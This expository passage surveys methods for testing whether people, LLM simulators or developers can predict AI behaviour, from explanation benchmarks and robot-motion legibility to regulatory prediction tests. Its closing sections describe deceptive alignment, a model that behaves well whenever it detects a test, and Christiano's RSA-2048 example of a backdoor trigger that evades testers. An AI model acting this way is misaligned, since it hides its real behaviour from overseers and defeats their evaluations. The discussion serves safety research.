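An observer can easily predict a yes/no answer exactly but cannot guess the precise wording of a model's summary. An explanation might still narrow down what the summary will contain. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, adapted the test to outputs like summaries by dividing each explanation into small pieces of information, which they call atomic units.

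For example, GPT-4 Turbo might explain that a news summary should include the key event and any important quotation. If a new article contains both, it counts as simulatable. The researchers then check the model's summary of that article:

precision = units of the explanation that appear in the new output ÷ all units of the explanation

A summary that gives the event but leaves out the quotation scores 1/2. Medical advice needs a different rule, because the recommendation doesn't repeat the symptoms in the patient's question. The researchers therefore divided the units into facts about the patient, which had to appear in the new question, and suggested actions, which had to appear in the new answer.

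The average precision for summaries was 0.81 with chains of thought and 0.89 with post-hoc explanations. For medical advice, it was 0.51 and 0.59. Generality was also lower for medical advice, at 0.20 and 0.26, compared with about 0.5 for summaries. Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that the test suits tasks that depend on a skill, such as picking out the main points of an article, better than tasks that depend on knowledge.

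Some of this gap may come from the method, because GPT-4 Turbo divided the explanations correctly 96% of the time for news but only 57% of the time for medicine. When the researchers showed the model its old explanation and had it write new outputs, precision rose to 1.00. They conclude that the low medical scores reflect the model's failure to follow its own explanations. This check shows that the scoring can be accurate when an output follows the explanation, but not that it is accurate in other cases.

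A larger problem with treating these scores as evidence about people's understanding is that nobody predicted anything. The annotators only marked whether each unit was present in the new input and the new output. The scores therefore measure how consistently the model follows its explanations, on the assumption that readers would expect it to. The human evaluation also had no condition without explanations. Almost any news summary mentions the key event, so a reader could have predicted that the model's summary would mention it without seeing the explanation.

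### A benchmark without human observers

All these tests take many hours of human work, so researchers increasingly replace the human observer with an LLM simulator. *ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark that runs without human observers and consists of yes/no questions about twelve topics related to AI safety, such as moral dilemmas, hiring decisions and requests for harmful information.

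The questions deliberately have no objectively correct answer. If a benchmark used calculus problems, a calculus lesson would help the observer predict a model that is usually right, even though the lesson contains nothing about the model. The questions come from templates with five blanks, each with 15 possible phrases. The researchers kept some phrases back for the test so that the observer faced partly new situations.

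The observer was GPT-4, and the target systems were two small open models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. For each test question, GPT-4 saw the ten most similar training questions with the target's answers and, in some conditions, explanations of those answers. It then predicted the probability that the target would say "yes". The main score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a predicted probability is from the true one:

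KL = y × ln(y ÷ p) + (1 − y) × ln((1 − y) ÷ (1 − p))

Here y is the target's real probability of outputting "yes" and p is the prediction. A perfect prediction scores 0. If the target outputs "yes" with probability 0.8 and the observer predicts 0.6, the score is about 0.09. Without explanations, GPT-4's average score was close to 0.09 on many of the topics.

Mills and colleagues tested four kinds of explanation: similar questions that the target answered differently, the target's own step-by-step reasons, and two measures of which words influenced its answers. On average across all topics, GPT-4 predicted the target no better with any of these explanations than with examples alone. On some topics, a simple statistical model that used no explanations predicted the target better than GPT-4 did.

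This result could mean that the explanations contained nothing useful or that GPT-4 couldn't use them. The researchers tested the second possibility by giving GPT-4 explanations they knew to be true, and its predictions improved. This makes it more likely that the problem lay in the ordinary explanations. Results from GPT-4 and human observers mostly agreed, and the researchers recommend using the benchmark alongside human tests.

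### ConSim and its anonymised classes

*ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) used LLM simulators to compare explanations of text classifiers, such as one that reads a short biography and names the person's profession. The explanations were based on "concepts", which are patterns in the classifier's internal activity that the researchers describe in a few words. A concept that counts towards "dentist" might have the description "dentistry, teeth".

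The test has three phases:

1. In the initial phase, the simulator reads a description of the task and, in some conditions, a list of the concepts that matter most for each class.
2. In the learning phase, it sees texts with the classifier's outputs, sometimes with the concepts that influenced each output.
3. In the evaluation phase, it predicts the classifier's outputs for new texts, without any explanations for them.

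As in Hase and Bansal's test with people, the classifier labels half of the texts correctly and the other half incorrectly. With GPT-4o-mini as the simulator, the researchers could run 24,560 combinations of classifier, data and explanation method for about seven dollars. They ranked the methods by how often each beat the others under the same conditions. Non-negative matrix factorisation came first, and two other methods ranked below giving no explanation. The rankings were similar with two versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 as the simulator.

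However, when the simulator saw the real class names, explanations did not detectably change its scores. Poché and colleagues suspected that GPT-4o-mini was ignoring the concepts and classifying the texts itself. They therefore added conditions that replaced the names with labels such as "Class_0". A simulator that recognises a surgeon's biography must then work out which label means "surgeon" before it can use this to make a prediction. In these conditions, explanations clearly improved the scores.

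### High scores without information about the classifier

In September 2026, two of the ConSim researchers and several new colleagues published a critique of this approach, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*. They repeated the test with different classifiers, on three of the four original datasets and three others. They used four open models as simulators, the largest with about 15 billion parameters. In one condition, the simulator received only the task description and the class names, without any explanations or outputs that could show how the classifier behaved. It still scored above 0.7 on several datasets.

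Since the classifier was wrong about half of the texts, a simulator that always named the true class would score 0.5. The score is the average of two agreement rates:

score = 0.5 × (agreement on texts the classifier got right) + 0.5 × (agreement on texts it got wrong)

The first rate can't be higher than 1, so for their average to reach 0.7, the second must be at least (0.7 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 0.4. The simulator therefore gave the same wrong answer as the classifier on at least 40% of the classifier's errors. If it matched only 90% of the classifier's correct answers, it must have matched half of the errors.

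A simulator can predict a classifier's mistakes if the same texts mislead both. Suppose a biography describes a psychologist who teaches at a university, and the correct label is "psychologist". The classifier labels it "professor", and the simulator predicts "professor" because it would label the text that way too. For a human observer, this would be projection that happened to give the right prediction. Balancing correct and incorrect outputs stops observers from scoring well by knowing the correct labels, but they can still score well by making the same mistakes as the system.

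The fairer baseline is therefore the score without any information about the classifier. If a simulator scores 0.70 without explanations and 0.72 with them, its gain over that baseline is (0.72 − 0.70) ÷ (1 − 0.70) = 0.07. The best explanations typically added one to three points for three of the four simulators, but they made the predictions of the fourth, Llama 3.1, slightly worse.

Several other results suggest that the simulators mostly did the classification task themselves. On IMDB film reviews, their predictions almost always matched the review's true sentiment but matched the classifier's output only about half the time. For the dentist class, one method's main concept was described as "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth", while another's was about scholarship and professors and counted against the class. Yet both methods had an average score of 0.712 on the set of professions that included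 dentists. Instructing the simulator to reproduce the classifier's output even where it would disagree generally lowered its scores.

The researchers caution that this doesn't prove the simulators ignored the explanations. The explanations may instead have contained little useful information. They made a clearer difference on texts labelled with easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where the simulators did less well without them.

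### Explanations that reveal hidden labels

The critique also found a problem with hiding the class names to prevent this shortcut. The researchers invented an empty kind of explanation, called "classes-as-concepts", that only names the class the classifier outputs. If the classifier outputs "surgeon", the explanation is "surgeon".

With the real names visible, this explanation is useless, scoring only 0.002 more than no explanation. But when "surgeon" is replaced by "Class_0", the same explanation reveals that "Class_0" means "surgeon", so the simulator can classify each biography itself and translate the result into the right label. In the anonymised conditions, classes-as-concepts beat every real method, scoring on average 0.138 higher than no explanation and 0.022 higher than the best real method.

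The empty explanation contains nothing about why the classifier calls someone a surgeon or when it makes mistakes. A method can therefore do well under anonymisation just by revealing which label is which. Removing the class names from the explanations wouldn't fully fix this, because a concept described as "dentistry, teeth" identifies the dentists just as well.

This weakens the evidence from the original ConSim experiments, where explanations clearly helped only when the classes were anonymous. Some of the benefit may have come from real information about the classifier, but the scores don't show how much. Both shortcuts are less likely to affect *ALMANACS* because it has no true labels to guess and no hidden labels to reveal. Its simulator could still do well if its own answers to the questions happened to resemble the target's.

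### How far simulators agree with people

The case for replacing people with LLM simulators relies partly on studies of how often the two agree. The usual measure, Cohen's kappa, allows for agreement by chance in the same way that the gain over baseline allows for guessing:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

In Chen and colleagues' study, GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. On the yes/no questions, kappa was 0.486 between GPT-4 and people and 0.504 between people. On the task of choosing a reply, the values were 0.296 and 0.265, and neither was good. Limpijankit and colleagues found higher agreement when the task was to mark which parts of an explanation appeared in a medical question or answer. Kappa ranged from 0.54 to 0.74 between GPT-4 Turbo and three annotators, and from 0.73 to 0.76 among the annotators.

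These are mainly reading tasks. In one, the observer works out what follows from an explanation, and in the other, the observer checks whether a piece of information is present. A language model may read a text much as people do but predict another system's behaviour differently when the text doesn't determine the answer.

Agreement was poor on that harder task. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, the weaker judge gave the same prediction as people 60.1% of the time without explanations and 59.1% with them, which is a kappa of only about 0.2 if chance agreement is 50%. The stronger judge agreed with people even less often, averaging about 57% across the seven question types. A more capable simulator will not necessarily give results closer to those for people.

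A simulator's individual predictions might not need to match people's if it ranked explanation methods in the same order as people would. Poché and colleagues cite work by De Bona and colleagues in which conclusions from simulators tended to correlate with those from human studies, but acknowledge that there is no proof people would produce the same ranking as their simulators. Similar rankings from three language models don't prove this either, since the models may share the same shortcuts.

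If added text improves a simulator's score, and the test rules out leaked labels, then the text contains something that helps a capable reader predict the system. Simulators are therefore useful for screening many explanation methods before testing a few on people. But people may not find or use the same information. In the one study here that tested both kinds of observer with and without explanations, the simulators improved far more than the people. If a simulator does not improve, that is only weak evidence that people would not, unless the researchers have shown, as Mills and colleagues did, that the simulator can use a good explanation.

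## Predicting what game-playing agents and robots will do next

In the tests described so far, observers predicted single answers. An agent that plays a game or moves around a room makes a series of choices, and each choice changes the situation it faces next. Observers may try to predict its next move, its next ten moves or where it is heading, and they can be right about one and wrong about another.

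### A tank with four possible targets

In *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020) studied how well ordinary people understand a reinforcement-learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The 124 participants came from Oregon State University. None was majoring in computer science or had taken an AI course, though 78% had played strategy games for at least ten hours.

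The researchers built a simple strategy game. The agent controls a tank in the middle of a map and must attack one of four objects around it, which may be enemies or friends. It gains points when enemies lose health and loses points when it or its friends lose health. After destroying an object, it moves to a new map with its remaining health.

At each of 14 decisions, participants clicked on the object they thought the agent would attack and wrote down why. They then saw what it did. A control group of about 30 people saw nothing more. Three other groups of about the same size also saw an explanation of the agent's choice, in the form of saliency maps, "reward bars", or both. The saliency maps highlighted the objects that most affected the agent's estimates.

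The reward bars showed the estimates themselves. For each possible target, the agent estimates the future points it would get from six kinds of reward, such as damage to enemy forts, and adds them up:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

Here s is the situation, a is an action, c is a kind of reward, and Q_c is the agent's estimate of how many points of that kind it will get in the future. The agent takes the action with the highest total. Suppose it expects attacking a large fort to bring +150 for enemy damage and −60 for friendly damage, and attacking a small fort to bring +80 and −10. The totals are 90 and 70, so it attacks the large fort. The bars show that it accepts more friendly damage in return for more enemy damage.

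Each correct click earned one point, and with four objects to choose from, random clicking would score 25%. This baseline is too low for some maps, because when only one of the objects was an enemy, anyone who assumed that the agent attacks enemies could pick the target. In one such case, nearly everyone picked it.

After the last decision, participants described the agent's method in their own words. The researchers gave 25 points for each of four ideas: that the agent acts consistently, that it maximises its score, that it attacks enemies rather than friends, and that it prefers large, healthy targets. They added a few points for subtler observations and took some off for misconceptions. Two researchers, one of whom had helped to design the agent, independently marked the same fifth of the answers and agreed 90.2% of the time. One of them then marked the rest.

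### Better descriptions without better predictions

People who saw both explanations wrote significantly better descriptions than the control group (p = .005). The published analysis implies a gap of about 23 points out of 100. People who saw only saliency maps or only reward bars did not do significantly better than the control group.

Some of the gap may come from participants describing the display. Of the 46 who wrote that the agent maximises its score, 36 had seen reward bars, which show the scores and their totals. Writing this earned 25 points, which alone would put people who saw the bars about ten points ahead, on average, of those who didn't. The statement is true, but a participant could get it from the screen without learning how the agent behaves.

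The bars also helped a few people notice a flaw in the agent. It often predicted heavy penalties for hurting its own side even when it was about to attack an enemy. During training it had sometimes chosen targets at random, including friendly ones, and its estimates still allowed for such accidents after the random choices had stopped. Only eight participants noticed that it overestimated these penalties, and all eight had seen reward bars.

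The better descriptions did not lead to consistently better predictions. Each of the four groups predicted best at several of the 14 decisions, and no group improved over time. At three decisions, people who saw both explanations did worst and the control group did best. At one of these, a control participant predicted the target correctly by picking the enemy with the lowest health. A participant who saw both explanations tried to combine the agent's health, the enemies' health and which side each object was on, and chose the wrong target.

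People who saw reward bars found the explanations more mentally demanding than those who saw only saliency maps. A shorter report on the experiment, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), adds that people with both explanations ran out of time on 17 occasions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. People with both also had more saliency maps to read than the group that saw only saliency maps, so the experiment can't separate the effects of combining two explanations and of having more to look at.

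Reward bars may have helped participants predict one of the agent's odd habits. The agent ignored enemy tanks whenever it had another enemy to attack, presumably because none of the six kinds of reward was for damaging tanks. Many participants expected it to attack a tank that was threatening a friendly city, as a human player might, and at one such decision 77% of all participants were wrong. At all three decisions involving an enemy tank, the groups with reward bars predicted better than the groups without them. However, the researchers found this pattern by looking back through the results, and it is based on only three decisions.

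People may still be able to learn to predict such an agent, even though these participants didn't improve. They saw 14 decisions that differed in many ways, while Vicki's observers improved after 50 examples of one question. To predict the agent's next move, a person also needs to know both its goal and how it will pursue that goal. She may understand that it maximises its score but be unable to work out which fort will bring the most points.

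### Predictable motion and legible motion

People who work beside a robot often have to infer its goal from how it moves. If a robot arm reaches towards two cups on a table, a person who wants one of them needs to know early which cup the robot will take.

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguish predictable motion from legible motion. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the robot's goal would expect. It is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer the goal from the motion quickly and confidently.

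Both formulas assume that the observer expects the robot to be efficient, much as Dennett's intentional stance assumes that an agent is rational. If C is the cost of a path, such as its length, then

predictability(path) = exp(−C(path))

The cheapest path to the goal is therefore the most predictable. For legible motion, the formula first needs the probability that an observer who has seen part of the path would give to each goal G:

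P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) × exp(−C(path so far) − V_G(now)) ÷ exp(−V_G(start))

V_G is the cost of the cheapest route to G from a given point, and P(G) is how likely the observer thought G was before the robot moved. A goal becomes less likely if the robot has taken a detour from the best route to it. Motion legibility is the average probability of the true goal over the whole movement, with more weight on the early part:

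motion legibility = ∫ P(true goal | path up to t) × f(t) dt ÷ ∫ f(t) dt, where f(t) = T − t

T is the time at which the movement ends, so the weight f(t) falls steadily to zero.

### Two cups on a table

Suppose the robot's hand is 40 cm from its target, a cup straight ahead. Another cup stands 30 cm to the right of the first, so it is 50 cm from the hand. The observer thinks the two cups are equally likely to be the target, and every 10 cm of path adds 1 to the penalty.

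If the hand moves 20 cm straight ahead, it is 20 cm closer to the first cup and about 14 cm closer to the second. The path so far is the same length whichever cup is the goal, so it cancels out. The cups' weights are exp(2.0) = 7.4 and exp(1.4) = 4.0, and the probability of the first cup is 7.4 ÷ (7.4 + 4.0) = 0.65.

Now suppose the hand first moves 20 cm forwards and to the left, the side away from the second cup, ending up 12 cm to the left of the straight path. It is about 13 cm closer to the first cup but less than 2 cm closer to the second. The probability that it is reaching for the first cup is then 0.76.

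| Distance moved | Straight path | Bent path |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| 20 cm | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| 30 cm | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Average, with weights of 3, 2 and 1 | 0.62 | 0.70 |

The bent path shows the goal earlier but is about 47 cm long instead of 40, which makes it about half as predictable (exp(−0.68) ≈ 0.5). Someone who already knew which cup was the robot's goal would wonder why it was swinging to the left.

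Dragan and colleagues' experiments with people supported their formulas' prediction that the two properties can conflict. A bigger swing would raise the formula's score further, but at some point it stops helping real observers. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) limited how surprising the robot's path could be and tested the results on novice users. Exaggerated motion made the goal significantly easier to infer as long as it stayed within the limit. Motion that went beyond the limit confused people, and they were significantly less confident that they knew what the robot intended.

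These benefits can carry over to working with a robot. Dragan (2015), in *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, tested predictable and legible motion in a physical task that people and a robot did together. The results suggest that such motion improves performance, makes collaboration more fluent and increases people's trust and comfort.

Motion legibility depends on the observer knowing the possible goals. If a robot swings to the left to show that it is reaching for the left of two cups, an observer could think it wants a spoon lying to the left of both. The observer's position matters too, because a bend in the robot's path that is obvious from above may be hard to see from the side. Even an observer who infers the right goal may know nothing else about the robot, such as what it will do if the cup is empty.

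### People and programs in a grid world

In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) had people predict several moves in a row by an agent in a small grid containing walls and coloured blocks. The agent could take six different actions. The researchers wrote ten scripts for it, such as walking clockwise around the edge or carrying a green block to a corner. Ten people also acted out the scripts to provide examples of human play.

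Another 25 people then watched a human player's first 20 moves and predicted the next five. A further study used the same procedure for the scripted agents. Before predicting, participants saw three other examples of the agent's behaviour.

The researchers compared people with their own algorithm, ROTE, which doesn't try to work out the agent's beliefs or goals. A language model writes many short programs that might explain the moves so far, and the algorithm weights each program by how well it fits:

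P(program | moves) ∝ P(program) × Π P(each move | program)

The algorithm gives the move a program predicts a probability of 1 − ε and divides ε equally among the other five moves. With ε = 0.1, for example, the predicted move has a probability of 0.9 and each other move has 0.02. If two programs have the same prior and one gets one more move wrong, that program therefore becomes 45 times less likely than the other. The algorithm then runs the most likely programs forward to predict what comes next.

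The table shows how often the algorithms correctly predicted the agent's moves over about ten steps. For each method, it gives the best result among the language models that the researchers tried.

| Method | Scripted agents | Human players |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice among six actions | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| AutoToM, which infers beliefs and goals | 20.2% | 15.6% |
| A language model asked for the next action | 34.0% | 17.6% |
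| ROTE | 52.2% | 32.9% |

On scripted agents, ROTE did not do significantly worse than people, either for the next move (p = .31) or over several moves (p = .17). Jha and colleagues also say its predictions of human players reached human level. But the study was small and could easily have missed a real difference. The conditions also differed. People saw three extra examples, which gave them an advantage over ROTE, and predicted only five moves ahead.

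The results also differed between tasks, which the average doesn't show. When predicting human players, ROTE did better than people on some repetitive patterns, such as moving up if possible and otherwise down. People did much better than ROTE at predicting players who were moving all the pink blocks to a corner, an obvious goal. They were also better at predicting a clockwise patrol, so their advantage extended to at least one routine.

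Random guessing is a weak baseline for such tasks. An agent walking around the edge of an empty 10-by-10 grid makes nine moves along each side before it turns. Always predicting that it will repeat its last move gives the right next move 89% of the time. Someone who uses this rule to predict the next five moves at once will get 67% of them right without knowing that the agent turns at corners. The researchers found almost no correlation (0.06) between ROTE's accuracy and how often the agent repeated an action, but this doesn't show how well the simple rule would score.

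### Scoring a sequence of actions

Errors build up when an observer predicts several moves at once. If she has a 90% chance of getting each move right, independently of the others, her chance of getting five in a row right is 0.9⁵, or 59%, and her chance of getting ten is 35%. Real errors are often not independent, because once she has predicted the wrong square for the agent, she may correctly predict what it would do from there and still be wrong about its actual next move.

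A tester can avoid this by showing the observer the real situation before each prediction, as Anderson and colleagues did. This better measures whether she understands the agent's individual choices. Asking for the whole sequence at once tests whether she can follow the agent's plan without help, which matters to someone who intends to leave the agent unsupervised. Using both methods shows how much accuracy the observer loses when nobody corrects her.

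Comparing predictions with the real moves one by one can also be too strict. In one of the grid-world scripts, an agent away from the edge alternates between moving left and moving up. If it goes left, up, left, up, left and the observer predicts up, left, up, left, up, she scores zero out of five, even though she has understood the pattern and her predicted final position is only one square diagonally from the real one. The tester should therefore also record the distance between the predicted and real positions.

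The timing of a correct prediction matters too. A person who realises that the robot wants her cup when its hand is already on the handle has learned this too late to act on it. A tester can stop the movement at several points, ask for the goal each time, and use the weights from the formula for motion legibility:

early score = Σ (T − t) × correct(t) ÷ Σ (T − t)

Here correct(t) is 1 if the observer names the right goal at time t and 0 if she doesn't. Suppose a movement lasts ten seconds and the tester asks for the goal after each of the first nine seconds. An observer who is right from the second question onwards scores 36 ÷ 45 = 0.80, while one who is right only from the eighth scores 3 ÷ 45 = 0.07. With two equally likely goals, the baseline is 0.5, the average score of an observer who picks one at random and never changes her mind. If observers give probabilities instead of single answers,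 the tester can also see whether an early answer was a lucky guess.

Questions about the goal and questions about the next step need separate scores. If the robot's hand will move forwards whichever cup is its goal, an observer can predict that step correctly without knowing the goal. She may also know which cup is the goal but expect a straight path when the robot takes a bent one.

As in the Sally-Anne task, a test is most informative when different ideas about the agent lead to different predictions. One grid-world agent follows the wall clockwise. Another visits the four corners clockwise but tries to avoid coloured blocks. When there are no blocks along the edge, the two behave alike, and an observer can predict either one's moves without knowing which she is watching. If the tester puts a block on the edge, an observer who has misunderstood the agent will predict the wrong move.

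A self-driving car's choices also matter much more in some situations, such as heavy traffic, than on an empty road. Anderson and colleagues describe work by Huang and colleagues that identified these "critical" situations and found that seeing them helped people put more trust in the better-trained of two driving agents. A test that gave every second of a drive the same weight would mostly measure easy predictions, such as that a car on an empty road will keep going.

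The tester can also ask the observer what influenced an action, which is a form of explanation test. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), participants predicted the next move of an agent that played Pacman and circled the parts of the screen that they thought had influenced that move. Circles are easier to compare with the agent's real inputs than a written description is.

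### Language-model agents that use tools

Many language models now act as agents, working through a task by opening files, running programs or searching the web. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, a workshop proposal, argue that such systems may make people's mental models harder to form and study. They cite recent work on agentic systems by Brachman and colleagues (2025) and Petridis and colleagues (2026), but list both as examples of research using interviews and open-text questions. Their examples of prediction tests and comprehension scales include Anderson and colleagues' tank experiment and studies of other, older kinds of system.

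Jha and colleagues tested how well algorithms, rather than people, could predict the actions of language-model agents doing household chores in a simulator. The algorithms had to predict which of 19 tools an agent would use next. ROTE was right 53.7% of the time, and a language model asked directly was right at most 33.3% of the time. The experiment tested one choice near the end of each task and ignored details such as which object the agent picked up. It therefore doesn't show whether a user could predict what such an agent would do or notice in time that it was about to make a mistake.

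Sanchez and colleagues give an example of how a wrong prediction could cause harm. Programmers use a .gitignore file to list files that the version-control program Git should leave out of its records. A user might believe that a coding agent can't read the listed files, and so send private data to the company that runs the model. She would be wrong about what information the system has, like the people who misjudged what a robot could see through a curtain.

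A tester could turn this into a prediction test. The observer sees a project folder with a password file listed in .gitignore, and reads a user's request to find out why the program can't connect to its database. She then predicts whether the agent will open the password file before it finishes, and whether it will ask permission first. The score shouldn't depend on the exact order of tool use, since the agent might reasonably read the settings before or after running the program. The tester should also run the agent many times and ask the observer for a probability. If the agent opens the file in 14 of 20 runs, an observer who says 70% has predicted better than one who is certain it will.

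## Asking developers to predict their own model

Most observers in the tests so far knew little about the system. A language model's developers know far more. They have its training data and its weights (the numbers set during training), and they can run it as often as they like. If even they can't predict what it will do, a regulator has reason to doubt them when they say it is safe.

### Turner's next-token test

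A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In *Ban development of unpredictable powerful models?*, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner (2023) proposed requiring developers to predict these probabilities for their own model.

Under his proposal, a government gives the developers hundreds of varied prompts they have not seen, with a new set for each attempt. One of his examples is the unfinished sentence "In the year 2042, humans finally". Without running the model, the developers predict its most likely next tokens and the probability of each. They pass if their average error across all the prompts is within a fixed tolerance. The government could give extra weight to important prompts, such as attempts to turn the model into an agent.

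Developers may use other AI systems to help them, but only systems whose outputs they can predict to the same standard. This rule prevents them from having an LLM simulator do the predicting for them, so they have to work up from models they already understand. Turner suggested that developers who could predict GPT-4 to that standard might be ready to use it to help them understand GPT-5.

Turner did not specify a formula for the error. For illustration, we can use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, with which Mills and colleagues scored yes/no predictions. For any number of tokens, it is

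KL = Σ p × ln(p ÷ q)

Here p is the model's real probability for a token and q is the developers' prediction. Suppose that only three tokens are possible, that the model gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and that the developers predicted 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Then

KL = 0.7 × ln(0.7 ÷ 0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 ÷ 0.3) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.2) ≈ 0.085

With a tolerance of 0.1 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms), the developers would pass on this prompt. If the government instead took the average gap between the logarithms of the real and predicted probabilities, the error would be about 0.48 and they would fail, so a tolerance is meaningful only for a specified measure.

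Averaging can also hide a large error on a single prompt. Suppose the developers' error is 0.05 nats on each of 199 prompts, but on the last one they give a probability of 1% to a token that the model gives 99%. If only one other token is possible, their error on that prompt is about 4.5 nats. Their average over all 200 prompts is still only about 0.07 nats, so they pass.

Turner expected the test to encourage companies to learn to predict their models and to build models that are easier to predict. It would also stop a company from getting quick approval by claiming that it had only slightly retrained an approved model, because if the changes were small and well understood, its developers should easily be able to predict the new version. He imagined applying the test at regular points during training as well as before release.

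Turner argued that developers would still need a model even if they could work out its outputs by hand, because they would laboriously predict a few hundred steps to get permission to run millions. The prompts also wouldn't require them to know the huge number of facts the model has memorised.

Turner first claimed that passing the test was sufficient grounds for deploying a powerful model. On 26 June 2023 he retracted that claim and recommended the test as one tool among several, adding that governments should probably ban powerful models indefinitely. On 26 March 2024 he stopped endorsing the proposal altogether, because he had realised that he didn't "believe in deceptive alignment". Deceptive alignment means that a model behaves well in training only because this helps it to pursue some other goal later. His reason concerns the danger that the test was meant to guard against, not whether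 the ability to predict a model shows that someone understands it.

### Armstrong's exam

Turner used fresh prompts so that developers couldn't memorise the answers. Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, had used the same method in *True understanding comes from passing exams* (2017). He wanted to know whether an AI had given a person real understanding, since an AI's statements can be true and still mislead. For example, an AI might truthfully report that a plan will reduce cancer but omit that this is because everyone will be dead.

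In Armstrong's design, an AI studies some new evidence and explains it to a person. The person then answers one yes-or-no question, drawn at random from an enormous set. The AI isn't told in advance which question will come up, and it earns its reward only if the person answers correctly. Suppose the set contains a million questions and the AI has made the person memorise the answers to 1,000 of them. If she guesses the rest, her chance of being right is only 50.05%. The AI will do better if it teaches her how to work the answers out.

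Many of the questions would be too technical for the person, so a second AI puts the chosen one into plainer words. This second AI has not seen the new evidence or the person's conversation with the first AI, so it can't give the answer away. Armstrong would choose questions for which "yes" and "no" seem about equally likely before the new evidence comes in, and would include the opposite of every question so that somebody who always says "no" scores exactly half. The exam takes place only occasionally, to save effort, and without warning, so the AI always has to be ready.

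One reader objected that most questions in such a set could be unimportant to people, so a person might do well without learning what matters most. Armstrong agreed that this was a problem. Another reader thought the AI could teach people a compressed table of answers instead of real understanding. The reply was that people would have to run the table in their own minds, which understanding helps them do. This protection is weaker in Turner's test because developers can use computers as well as their own memories, so the test has to rely on his restriction on helper models instead of on human forgetfulness.

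### Chan's prediction evaluations

Governments could also ask developers for much coarser predictions. Alan Chan, in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, proposed having them forecast whether a model will pass or fail particular tests. He called this a prediction evaluation. His main example is a regulator who has to approve risky models before release:

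1. The developer submits the model and the results of its initial evaluations, and the regulator builds a separate set of test evaluations. These involve the same kind of task but can use more varied inputs.
2. The regulator puts the developer in a monitored environment where it can't run the test evaluations on the model.
3. The regulator describes the test evaluations to the developer in detail.
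4. The regulator asks whether the model will succeed at each one, "yes" or "no".
5. The developer hands in its predictions.
6. The regulator compares them with what the model actually does.

The test evaluations should differ from the initial ones in ways that matter in real use. For example, if the initial evaluations tested whether the model could help make certain chemical weapons, the test evaluations could cover different weapons. The regulator could also give the model a tool, such as web search, that it didn't have before.

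Chan treats accuracy close to 50% as a sign of poor understanding. This works only if the model passes about half of the tests. He also suggests a better standard, comparing the developer with a reference group of independent people who know only basic facts about the model, such as its size and the computing power used to train it. A developer that does worse than the group probably has little idea how its evaluation results carry over to new situations. The regulator could then demand more evaluations, require closer monitoring or block the release.

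A developer that underestimates what its model can do may release something harmful, so a regulator might penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates. But this gives developers a reason to exaggerate what their models can do. Suppose a developer loses five points for saying that the model can't do a task when it can, and one point for the opposite mistake. If it thinks there is a 20% chance that the model can do the task, it expects to lose 0.2 × 5 = 1 point by answering "no" and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 points by answering "yes". It will therefore answer "yes", although it thinks "no" is four times as likely to be right. Chan suggests that regulators could also grade the reasoning behind each prediction, or penalise developers who consistently overestimate.

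Chan questions whether prediction evaluations are worth running at all. A developer that is unsure how far its results generalise could run a wider range of evaluations instead. If the model also behaves safely in those, the developer may be justified in trusting it even if some results were surprising. Accuracy may also vary too little between developers, or between models, to be useful. If nobody can predict evaluation results well, that would be worth knowing, but testing each developer to confirm it would add little. A regulator that withholds too much information from developers could also make accurate predictions impossible, even for a well-understood model. Chan recommends that companies first experiment internally, where they have less reason to cheat.

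### Hubinger's objection

AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger (2023), in *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations*, argued that ordinary tests of behaviour will not be enough to show that an advanced model is safe, because a deceptive model can behave well whenever it detects signs of a test. He therefore proposed testing the developers instead. In an understanding-based evaluation, they would have to show that they know what sort of model they have and why training produced it. They could use any method to learn this, and the standard would rise as models became more capable.

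Hubinger did not know how to build such an evaluation, and he found faults in the existing candidates. The trivial claim that every part of a model matters would pass causal scrubbing, a way of checking claims about which parts produce a behaviour. In an auditing game, investigators examine altered models, for instance to find a goal that researchers have planted. He thought this measures how good the investigators' tools are, not how well anyone understands a particular model.

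He considered prediction tests too, and thought it unclear that passing one would require the relevant kind of understanding. He spelled out his argument in a comment on Turner's post. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that a superintelligent AI has some goal of its own, and predicts text well in training only because this serves that goal.
2. On ordinary prompts, it behaves like an almost perfect predictor of text from the web.
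3. Developers can therefore predict its outputs by becoming good at predicting web text. They don't need to know anything about its goal or its inner workings.
4. A tester can use only the kinds of prompt that he is able to produce.
5. The AI acts differently when it knows that it has a good opportunity to act against its developers, and none of those prompts gives it one.

If this is true, developers can pass the test and still not know what the AI will do in the situation that matters most.

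A tester might try to fake such an opportunity. Hubinger thinks this can fail because of an example by Paul Christiano, which uses a number called RSA-2048. The number has 617 digits and is the product of two primes that nobody is known to have found. Christiano imagined a model that behaves badly only if it sees those two primes. The model can easily check a pair by multiplying them, but the testers can't put the right pair into a prompt because they don't know it. With a smaller number such as 8,633, finding the two primes takes some searching, while checking that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes one multiplication. If somebody factors RSA-2048 years after the model's release, the model may come across the answer and start to misbehave.

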